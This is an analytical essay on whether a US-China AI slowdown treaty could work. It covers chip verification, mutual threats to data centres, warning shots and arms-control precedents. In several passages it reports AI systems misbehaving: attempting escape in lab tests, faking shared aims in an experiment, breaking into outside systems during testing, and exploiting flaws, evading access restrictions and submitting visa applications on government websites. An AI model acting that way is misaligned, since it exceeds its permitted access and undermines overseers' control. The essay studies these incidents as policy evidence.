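Money is therefore a small obstacle, but Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. Work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and preventing side-channel leaks either has not begun or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to nearly complete coverage of the world's AI chips in about three years.

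Friedman also disputes Alexander's description of the system as "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side tried its hardest to cheat. Governments would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. This seems right, though a treaty only needs enough verification to make successful cheating slow or unlikely.

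How slowly a secret AI project would advance depends on how many chips the cheating country could hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long for a project with a tenth of the computing power, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times.

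These figures allow a rough check on the claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade. In *AI 2027* the leading company has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, so a hidden project with 1 percent would have a twentieth as much. The best guess is that it would take about ten times as long. A takeoff that takes the leading company one year would then take the hidden project about ten, with a likely range of five to fifteen. That fits the claim, but it assumes a one-year takeoff. If the leading company could complete the takeoff in ten weeks, which *AI 2027* describes as possible, the hidden project would need only about two years.

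A hidden project would also benefit from everyone else's published research. In the comments on its list of further work, the AI Futures Project reasons that ideas spread to secret projects but chips don't, so Plan A lets legal projects grow by adding chips and holds back the algorithms. A reader then asked what would stop a secret project from recreating algorithms that the rest of the world had agreed to avoid. Adding chips makes secret projects relatively weaker, but it also leaves more chips in the world that somebody could misuse.

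### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder piled up in a city trying to keep out fire. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On his reading of the project's estimates, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. Kokotajlo guesses that the speedup would be smaller, but even then the takeoff would last only about five weeks in 2033.

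The proposed remedy would let each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres. America would build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted authorisation from the rival country. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the authorisation and destroy the buildings. Kokotajlo favours third countries because neither side would have to attack the other's homeland, so the destruction need not start a world war.

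Chip factories and robots also have to stay in special zones that the rival can destroy, because a country that cheats could otherwise quickly replace its destroyed data centres. Davidson points out that by the later 2030s, these zones would have to contain most of the physical economy.

For this to deter anyone, a government has to catch cheating within days. In that time the cheating country could finish the banned work, or copy its best model to a safe place before its data centres are bombed. It might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system, and troops ready to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests building guardrails into AIs everywhere so that they refuse to help with cheating, and banning countries from keeping soldiers near their own overseas data centres.

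Davidson's greatest worry is that the injured government wouldn't retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under this deal, fear of losing its own data centres would discourage the injured government from destroying the cheat's. If America broke the deal, China could destroy the American machines and lose its own, or leave both intact and join the race. A government that would lose 60 percent of everything it values by retaliating should do so only if it expects to lose more by holding back. It would therefore have to be very sure that a fast takeoff was dangerous, and stay sure through changes of leader. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove American controls on its chip exports, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

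1a3orn worries about the opposite mistake. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can see missiles coming, and each side knows that the other has them. An AI takeoff would give no such signal. 1a3orn compares this to having no evidence of a missile launch except the conclusion of a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, that one might have happened. Governments would therefore suspect that the weapon was more likely to be used for some other purpose than to stop a takeoff. China might trigger the destruction because its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did, or an unstable American president might trigger it for no good reason. Friedman adds that each side would be tempted to strike first in a false alarm because the buildings are valuable and exposed.

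Davidson suggests that very reliable AIs could destroy the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm. Governments would have to let AIs make this decision years before AIs control nuclear weapons in the scenario, and they would hesitate over both for much the same reasons.

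Davidson would prefer that governments freeze the supply of chips and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. But better algorithms may produce models whose reasoning people can't read, whereas adding chips could get more out of models that people can still follow. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would begin with the freeze because governments could later allow more chips, while few would agree to demolish factories they had already built. The AI Futures Project has said it would like to see a scenario along these lines.

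Governments would need some way to settle ordinary disputes that falls between doing nothing and destroying the machines. 1a3orn argues that settling such disputes is much of what agreements are for. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from those the stronger country could impose by threats. The deal's lack of such a procedure may be hard to fix, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If only the two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and China is unlikely to accept a wider vote in which a group of democracies could outvote it.

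Kokotajlo answered that publishing research and keeping each country's compute vulnerable to the other would be a large improvement on today's situation, even if governments handled everything else imperfectly, case by case. This defends how the deal would work once both countries had signed, but 1a3orn's reply was about whether they would sign. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, while each country's power to wreck the other's economy would be definite from the first day, and a cautious official would want to know the rules before granting that power.

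### What each government can order and reveal

Friedman thinks Plan A assumes that each country has the other's strengths. China is good at directing firms and building quickly, but bad at independent audits and honest disclosure of anything linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but its government can't easily direct companies. Even if both governments were frightened, they would still lack the abilities the plan requires of them.

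Part of the difficulty for the United States is constitutional. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. 1a3orn objects that the plan's monitoring would put nearly everything people do with AI within the government's physical reach, and that promises to keep customers' data private cover only a small share of the computing power. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on publishing the most advanced models for anyone to run. Those changes would probably make it easier to pass. Another commenter on 1a3orn's essay doubted that the privacy protections would survive, because the governments carrying out the plan would gain power by dropping them.

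A participant in a policy hackathon studied China in more detail, though for a different treaty. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would pause the most powerful AI for 20 years. It relies on independent national regulators who license large models and can shut down projects that break the rules. The participant examined whether this plan would work under China's system of government and found problems at every level.

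Independent regulators are the least realistic part. Chinese agencies answer to the state and the Party, and they tend to enforce AI rules in selective campaigns. Local officials' careers depend on growth and investment. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to protect it. Companies might also cheat on their own, for instance by training several models that each fall below the legal limit and then combining them. The national government's interest in the treaty would also weaken as China learned to make its own advanced chips, another instance of Fearon's problem.

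Plan A avoids some of this because it relies on foreign inspectors and chip counts rather than on reports from Chinese regulators. It is more vulnerable to concealment by local officials. The plan aims to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI chips, but a provincial government might hide a data centre from both Beijing and the Americans. Chinese leaders could then sincerely declare everything they knew about, and the Americans would have trouble distinguishing the omission from deliberate cheating by Beijing.

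The hackathon study did find one encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites in China, working with Chinese bodies that sit under Party-led ministries. This shows that China can accept foreign inspectors without independent regulators, so Friedman slightly overstates the contrast between the two systems. However, opening civil nuclear sites to inspection is a much smaller concession than opening the computers that a country's companies and armed forces both depend on. The study also suggested that the United States and its leading laboratories might currently be the bigger obstacle to AI governance.

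Other countries would also have to agree. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, though both have their own governments and interests. Kyle Corbitt, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there in 2030, particularly if the sites are chosen to be "a soft target". Mowshowitz doesn't think this is one of the harder problems if the payment is large enough. But payment wouldn't remove the risk of being bombed, and a later Canadian government could reverse the decision.

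A third AI power would also complicate the threats. If Europe caught up, Davidson expects that some of its data centres would be within America's reach and others within China's. America could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone, and would have to trust China, its main rival, to help. Europe and China might also break the deal together.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, says it can survive fairly poor execution because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit on their own. This is plausible for transparency, since each laboratory that publishes its methods makes dangerous practices easier to spot. It is less plausible for the growth in chips, because a half-working system for destroying them could leave the world with all the chips that Davidson likens to tinder and no reliable way to get rid of them.

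### A deal in 2029 and a forecast for 2027

All of these preparations take time, and the AI Futures Project now expects less of it. In *AI 2040*, the president elected in November 2028 makes the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, shortly before that president would take office.

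On November 10, 2026, the project moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. The evidence includes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. If METR is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

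The forecast and the plan don't strictly contradict each other, since the forecast describes what happens without a slowdown. The AI Futures Project also says that it chose dates because a concrete story needs them, and that it would like governments to adopt something like Plan A soon. But the dates affect whether the plan can work. If AIs can replace the researchers by mid-2027 and the takeoff then lasts about a year, superintelligence arrives in mid-2028, before the election that is supposed to produce the deal. The takeoff would have to last more than a year and a half to leave any time for a president who takes office in January 2029.

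Bringing the deal forward to 2027 creates other problems. It would need the current president's support, whereas the scenario relies on a campaign about AI to give the next president a mandate. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and it would then have to be installed in both countries' data centres. Inspectors would also be trying to catch cheats who had help from superhuman AI researchers.

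A faster takeoff would also change the bargaining. If America is ahead when it begins, its lead grows quickly, so America might expect 80 of the 100 points without a deal and China only 10. Both would still prefer a deal that gave America between 80 and 90 points. But the enforced tie that is supposed to attract China is far outside that range, and any deal within it would give America the kind of permanent superiority that Yishan thinks China would reject. America might accept a tie only if it strongly feared losing control.

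The United States could take some steps without waiting for China. The project's shorter-term proposals include requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and only 20 percent for research. Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American progress. If he is right, Washington could gain some time before any deal was signed. The further Chinese laboratories could get with their own chips and methods, without an American model to follow, the less time it would gain.

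## Does a frightening incident bring people to agree?

A deal with China would require leaders in two capitals to change their minds quickly, and in many stories a warning shot causes this. The leaders wouldn't have to accept the authors' whole view of the danger. In the bargaining example with a confident China, a 5 percent risk of ruin was enough to make a deal possible if both governments believed in it. But the incident would have to convince both governments at about the same time, and early enough to matter.

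### From incident to policy

For a warning shot to work, an AI has to do something alarming while there is still time to react. People have to attribute the event to AI and be surprised enough by it to change their beliefs, and the new beliefs have to turn them against further AI development. Someone also needs to have a policy ready, because frightened governments usually turn to proposals that already exist.

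Each of these steps could be likely and the whole sequence still improbable. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. For two countries to agree, the last four steps have to succeed in both, and if the two react independently, the chance drops to 0.8^9, or about 13 percent. Alarm in one country would probably spread to the other, so under these assumptions the chance is somewhere between 13 and 33 percent. The two governments would still have to negotiate after that.

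An early incident will probably involve a fairly weak AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that gave people a chance to stop it, so a disaster people survive may teach them little about superintelligence. If a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, AI companies could say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent one would have noticed.

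Such a pandemic would also be hard to trace to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of how it was made. The AI company might have deleted the attacker's conversations or choose not to disclose them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. People can also blame the wrong party. If an armed police robot fired on a crowd, the public might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer and overlook the developers of its AI.

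Cyberattacks are often easier to trace, but they surprise fewer people. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States. Another attack of that size would look familiar even if an AI had carried out most of it. Armed drones have become normal in a similar way, because each new use went only a little further than the last.

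Turning fear into restraint may be the hardest step. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans, and within a year Congress put large sums into education to help the United States catch up. Generals who see AI speed up their targeting are likely to want more of it, and a power company that loses its network to AI-assisted hackers may well buy AI to defend itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the September 11 attacks to illustrate the value of having a policy ready. Some American officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as their occasion, although the terrorists who organised them were based mainly in Afghanistan. Prepared politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But the example also gives reason for worry, because it shows that a prepared group can steer a frightened country towards a policy that has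 little to do with what frightened it, and people who want to win the AI race have proposals ready too.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests choosing the triggers in advance. Optimists and pessimists about AI would agree now that if, say, unemployment passed 25 percent or an engineered super-pandemic broke out, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Optimists could accept because they don't expect the triggers to occur, and pessimists because they do. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it. He says people have already rushed past many events they once called obvious red lines.

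### The case against waiting for one

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think hoping for a warning shot is callous and also bad strategy, because people interpret events according to what they already believe. Suppose an AI that manages a regional power grid causes a blackout that kills hundreds of people. Early reports might blame a storm, a faulty update or sabotage, and lawyers for the grid operator and the AI company would offer rival explanations. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have stopped following the story. On this view, campaigners have to persuade people beforehand, as they would if no disaster were coming.

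Even specialists can fail to recognise a signal they have been waiting for. Many safety researchers once said that catching an AI pretending to share its makers' aims would be a reason to stop. When Anthropic's Claude did something like this in an experiment, experts argued about whether it was the behaviour they had meant.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect each new warning sign to alarm people less than the last. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. AIs have tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only occasionally and in contrived settings, so people paid little attention. They expect a slightly more determined attempt, and then a more competent one, to be dismissed as old news. They add that danger need not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth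 of the planet, so there may never be an unmistakable sign while AIs are still weak enough to be safe.

They also doubt that engineers could learn enough from an incident. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI companies can't trace bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This also affects what governments can agree on. Two governments that know which part failed can agree to ban it, but otherwise they have to agree on something much broader.

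The sceptics' advice to carry on as if no shock were coming goes too far, though they are persuasive about unprepared people. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", which briefly draw governments' attention to a problem. Someone who expects such moments would draft legislation in advance, get to know the officials who might use it, and avoid using up credibility on proposals that have no chance yet.

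Leaders might also become frightened without an incident, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them too. Franklin Roosevelt took the atomic bomb seriously after physicists warned him about it in 1939, years before anyone had detonated one, and his government went on to build it.

### What Covid-19 is evidence for

Mowshowitz cites the pandemic as proof that politics can change suddenly. His examples are lockdowns, cash payments and vaccine mandates, and he thinks the mandates would have seemed a crazy violation of liberty until the alternative looked worse. He says better planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed it then.

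Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some biosecurity experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. Covid-19 drew the whole world's attention to pandemics, and nobody could rule out that a laboratory leak had caused it. Few scientists do the riskiest research, so a ban would have disrupted few people's work. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the issue may now be harder to deal with because it has become so political.

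These accounts are compatible. Governments took drastic measures against a disease that was already filling their hospitals, but did much less about the next pandemic. A slowdown in AI would mostly resemble action against a future pandemic, because people would have to give something up now to prevent a disaster worse than any they have seen.

Some of the emergency measures also produced a backlash. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring workers at large companies to get vaccinated or take regular tests, and that December Congress made the Pentagon drop its own vaccine mandate. Plan A has to last about ten years. A warning shot might lead a president to sign it, but if the fear fades in two years, the next two presidents would need another reason to keep it.

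The pandemic is better evidence for fast national action than for fast international agreement, because a lockdown protected the country that ordered it even if its neighbours did nothing. A government could also watch its own case numbers to see whether the policy was working. By contrast, a country that slows its AI companies alone may just fall behind, and it can't easily see what its rival is doing. Governments were much slower during the pandemic when they needed each other's consent. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States.

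### What a small group of forecasters expected

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The researchers asked each person what would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, used quick ratings to choose the most promising, and put those to two panels.

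One panel had 11 experts who were already worried and put the risk of extinction at 17 percent on average. The other had eight sceptical superforecasters, who put it at 0.25 percent. Panel members estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

Among the events that might occur by 2030, both panels found one warning shot especially informative: AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election or by freezing many people's assets for over a year. Only five experts answered this question. On average, they gave the event a 37 percent chance and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely, raising their estimate of that risk from 17 percent to about 32 percent. One of the five tripled their estimate, so the average increase among the other four was about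 1.6 times. The superforecasters' average rose by a factor of 13, almost entirely because one of them went from 0.1 to 10 percent.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study asked why the risk rose after a warning shot, when it might be expected to fall if warning shots alert people to the danger. A warning shot can lead people to reduce the risk and still be bad news, because it is more likely in a world where AI is dangerous. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where the risk of extinction is 30 percent, or a safer one, where it is 4 percent. Suppose also that warning shots occur in 60 percent of dangerous worlds and 14 percent of safer ones, which gives the experts' overall figure of 37 percent. After a warning shot, we are probably in a dangerous world, and the risk is about 25 percent. If people respond well enough to cut the risk by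 a quarter, it is still 19 percent, compared with 12 percent in worlds that had no warning shot.

So the experts' answers don't show that they expected a poor response. In another study, many of the same experts considered escalating incidents that killed large numbers of people or did great damage. Such incidents would have lowered their estimates, mostly because they expected people to react. The kind of incident seems to matter, though four to six experts per question is too few to rely on any one number. The researchers found the experts through referrals from the study's funder and the wider effective altruism community, and collected the answers well before the incidents of 2026.

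### Washington's response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The warning shot was a demonstrated ability; nobody had died and no network had gone down. Anthropic announced it itself, so there was no doubt about whose model it was.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could give national security agencies early access to their systems, but the government got no power to block a launch. About a week later, the government turned to export controls, citing national security and applying them to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers,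 as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

Mowshowitz considers the response to Mythos a real slowdown, and says that predicting it a few months earlier would have sounded fantastical. He is right that the response came quickly, but the slowdown was short. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some companies and agencies to use Mythos again, Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026). The White House had cleared both models by July 1, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026). The block lasted less than three weeks and covered two finished products, not the training of stronger ones.

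Parts of the government wanted the technology more than they feared it. Days before the export controls, technology officials at federal agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). Mowshowitz himself thinks the world was racing to superintelligence before Mythos and mostly still is.

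### Twenty visa applications

The incidents that followed were closer to what scenario writers have in mind. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic checked its own tests and found similar cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models involved, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

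The political reaction was modest. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding explanations from the two companies and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

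On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the hacking incidents Anthropic had reported in July and September.

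Yet these milder incidents produced the firmer response. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the same day that the administration would require AI companies to report such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that companies must also fix the problems, and that a White House task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Officials had processed none of them. The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. The mandate was the task force's first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

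This counts against the simplest version of the Lemoine effect, in which each incident gets less attention than the last. A likely explanation is that this time the AI had used the government's own websites. If so, the victim's identity matters more than the severity of the incident. That is discouraging for international agreement, because one government may see an incident in another's systems as somebody else's problem.

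| Step | Mythos, April to July | Website incidents, October |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming event in time to react | Yes, a new ability | Yes, though with little damage |
| People attribute it to AI | Yes, Anthropic announced it | Yes, Anthropic disclosed it |
| It surprises them | Yes | Partly, after the summer's incidents |
| They turn against further development | No, agencies wanted the model | No sign of it in the new rule |
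| A policy is ready | Export controls, for under three weeks | Mandatory reporting, with no stated penalty |

Attribution succeeded in both cases because Anthropic disclosed the incidents. The reporting rule could make such disclosure more dependable if the government enforces it, since companies would no longer choose which incidents to reveal.

Neither measure needed Beijing's consent, and export controls may even have made Washington less willing to make a deal. Washington uses them to keep technology out of foreign hands, so under them it treats a dangerous model as an asset to guard. But under Plan A, it would have to let Chinese inspectors into the data centres where companies train such models.

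## How fast have states agreed on dangerous technologies before?

In *AI 2040*, the American president proposes a deal in 2029, China accepts within the year, and inspectors from each country are soon working in the other. Governments have negotiated over dangerous technologies many times since 1945, and those negotiations give some idea of how unusual such a fast agreement would be.

### Eight attempts

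The UN, the US State Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency publish dates of signature and entry into force. The date of alarm is more a matter of judgement. In the table, it is the date of the first event, proposal or scientific finding that brought the danger to governments' attention.

| Agreement | Alarm | Talks begin | Signed | In force (years after talks began) | How long it lasted |
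|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, for international control of atomic energy | August 1945, Hiroshima | June 1946 | Never | Never | Deadlocked by December 1946 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954, fallout from an American test hits a Japanese fishing boat | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 (4.9) | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, against the spread of nuclear weapons | October 1958, Ireland's first proposal at the UN | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 (4.6) | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
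| Biological Weapons Convention | June 1925, a protocol bans their use in war | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 (6.6) | Still in force, despite secret Soviet violations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1915, chlorine attack at Ypres | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 (17.1) | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol, on gases that destroy ozone | June 1974, a scientific paper on the danger | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 (7.0) | Still in force |
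| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | None; an older treaty was due to expire in December 2009 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 (1.7) | 15 years; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal | August 2002, exposure of secret nuclear sites | October 2003 | Agreed July 2015, never signed | January 2016 (12.3) | The United States left in May 2018, after 28 months |

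The seven agreements that took effect did so a median of 6.6 years after talks began. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their governments began a new dialogue in September 2026. At the median pace, an agreement would take effect at the beginning of 2031 if counted from the first date, or in the spring of 2033 if counted from the second. Both are too late for *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments act.

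The median depends on when one starts counting. Diplomats spent the first years of the ozone talks on a general convention and only began negotiating the protocol itself in December 1986. Counting from then lowers the median to 4.9 years, which gives a date of spring 2029 or summer 2031.

Talks also tend to start long after the alarm is raised. Apart from New START, none of these agreements took effect within nine years of the alarm. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If that statement was the alarm, Plan A would have to follow it in about six years.

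### What made some of them quick

Cheap substitutes explain much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to be able to sell replacements, so the protocol threatened one of its products but not its business as a whole. The benefits were also large compared with the costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 2007 article on the ozone and climate treaties, cites estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion if no other country joined. The United States was therefore better off limiting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

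Governments have also had substitutes for the weapons and tests they gave up. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the nuclear powers go on testing underground. When Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The test ban was also a compromise over inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered no more than three. The two sides therefore left out underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes, and banned the kinds that other countries could detect from a distance. With the hardest issue set aside, negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in under two weeks.

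Biological and chemical weapons make a useful comparison because diplomats originally discussed them together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and within four years governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to sponsor it, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Governments took nearly 21 years longer to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones at short notice. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The chemical treaty took longer partly because of the inspections and partly because armies thought chemical weapons more useful than biological ones. The comparison raises doubts about Plan A, which needs governments to agree as quickly as they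 did on biological weapons, but with stricter inspections than those for chemical weapons.

New START combined speed with inspection. The United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, and the first inspections took place about two months after the treaty took effect. But only two countries had to agree, and equal limits left the balance between them roughly where it was. They also had long experience with arms control. American and Soviet inspectors had been visiting each other's missile sites since 1988, and the first START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate. Even with these advantages, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for work on nuclear weapons, partly to win Senate votes.

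Having few parties to a negotiation helps only if their goals are compatible. Iran and the other powers argued for over a decade, largely about whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Donald Trump then withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. Plan A would also have to last through changes of president, with US elections due in 2032 and 2036.

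### Ozone or the atomic bomb?

The Baruch Plan had almost none of these advantages. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or control everything dangerous in atomic energy, beginning with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

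The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. It regarded inspection as a cover for spying and expected America's allies to outvote it in the new authority. Accepting the plan would have meant stopping its own bomb project while the Americans kept their arsenal for the time being and permanently kept the knowledge to rebuild it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

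Few companies make the chips that AI depends on, just as few made CFCs. To bring other countries in, the Montreal Protocol restricted CFC trade with those that stayed out and, from 1990, had a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. Plan A similarly restricts chips to licensed customers and promises other countries a share of the computing power.

AI is much closer to the atomic bomb in terms of substitutes and relative power. Existing models can do a lot of what people want from AI, but a weaker model won't let a government dominate its rivals. If superintelligence is as powerful as the scenarios suppose, who controls it matters more than almost anything else the two governments could bargain over.

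Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to check from outside what their chips are doing. The ozone treaty had the unusual advantage that anyone can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. A year later a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and emissions soon fell.

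Plan A avoids one of the Baruch Plan's problems. The United States starts giving up its advantage early, when it opens its research to China, instead of keeping it until the last stage. This makes the offer more attractive to China than Baruch's was to the Soviet Union, but harder for an American president to make.

Eight cases are too few to establish much, and they were chosen from the famous ones. They leave out most proposals that never became a serious draft, as well as quick arrangements that weren't treaties. On September 27, 1991, for example, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and neither side inspected the other. Governments would look faster if this case were included, but slower if the list also covered the proposed ban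 on making material for nuclear bombs, which diplomats have discussed since the 1990s with almost no progress.

### Three summits in 2026

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has moved quickly by these standards, but it has not yet dealt with anything difficult. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Specialists who discussed the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) favoured the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn the same things about America, which may be one reason both governments were willing to talk.

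China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in New York in September as part of regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. People involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that they planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television.

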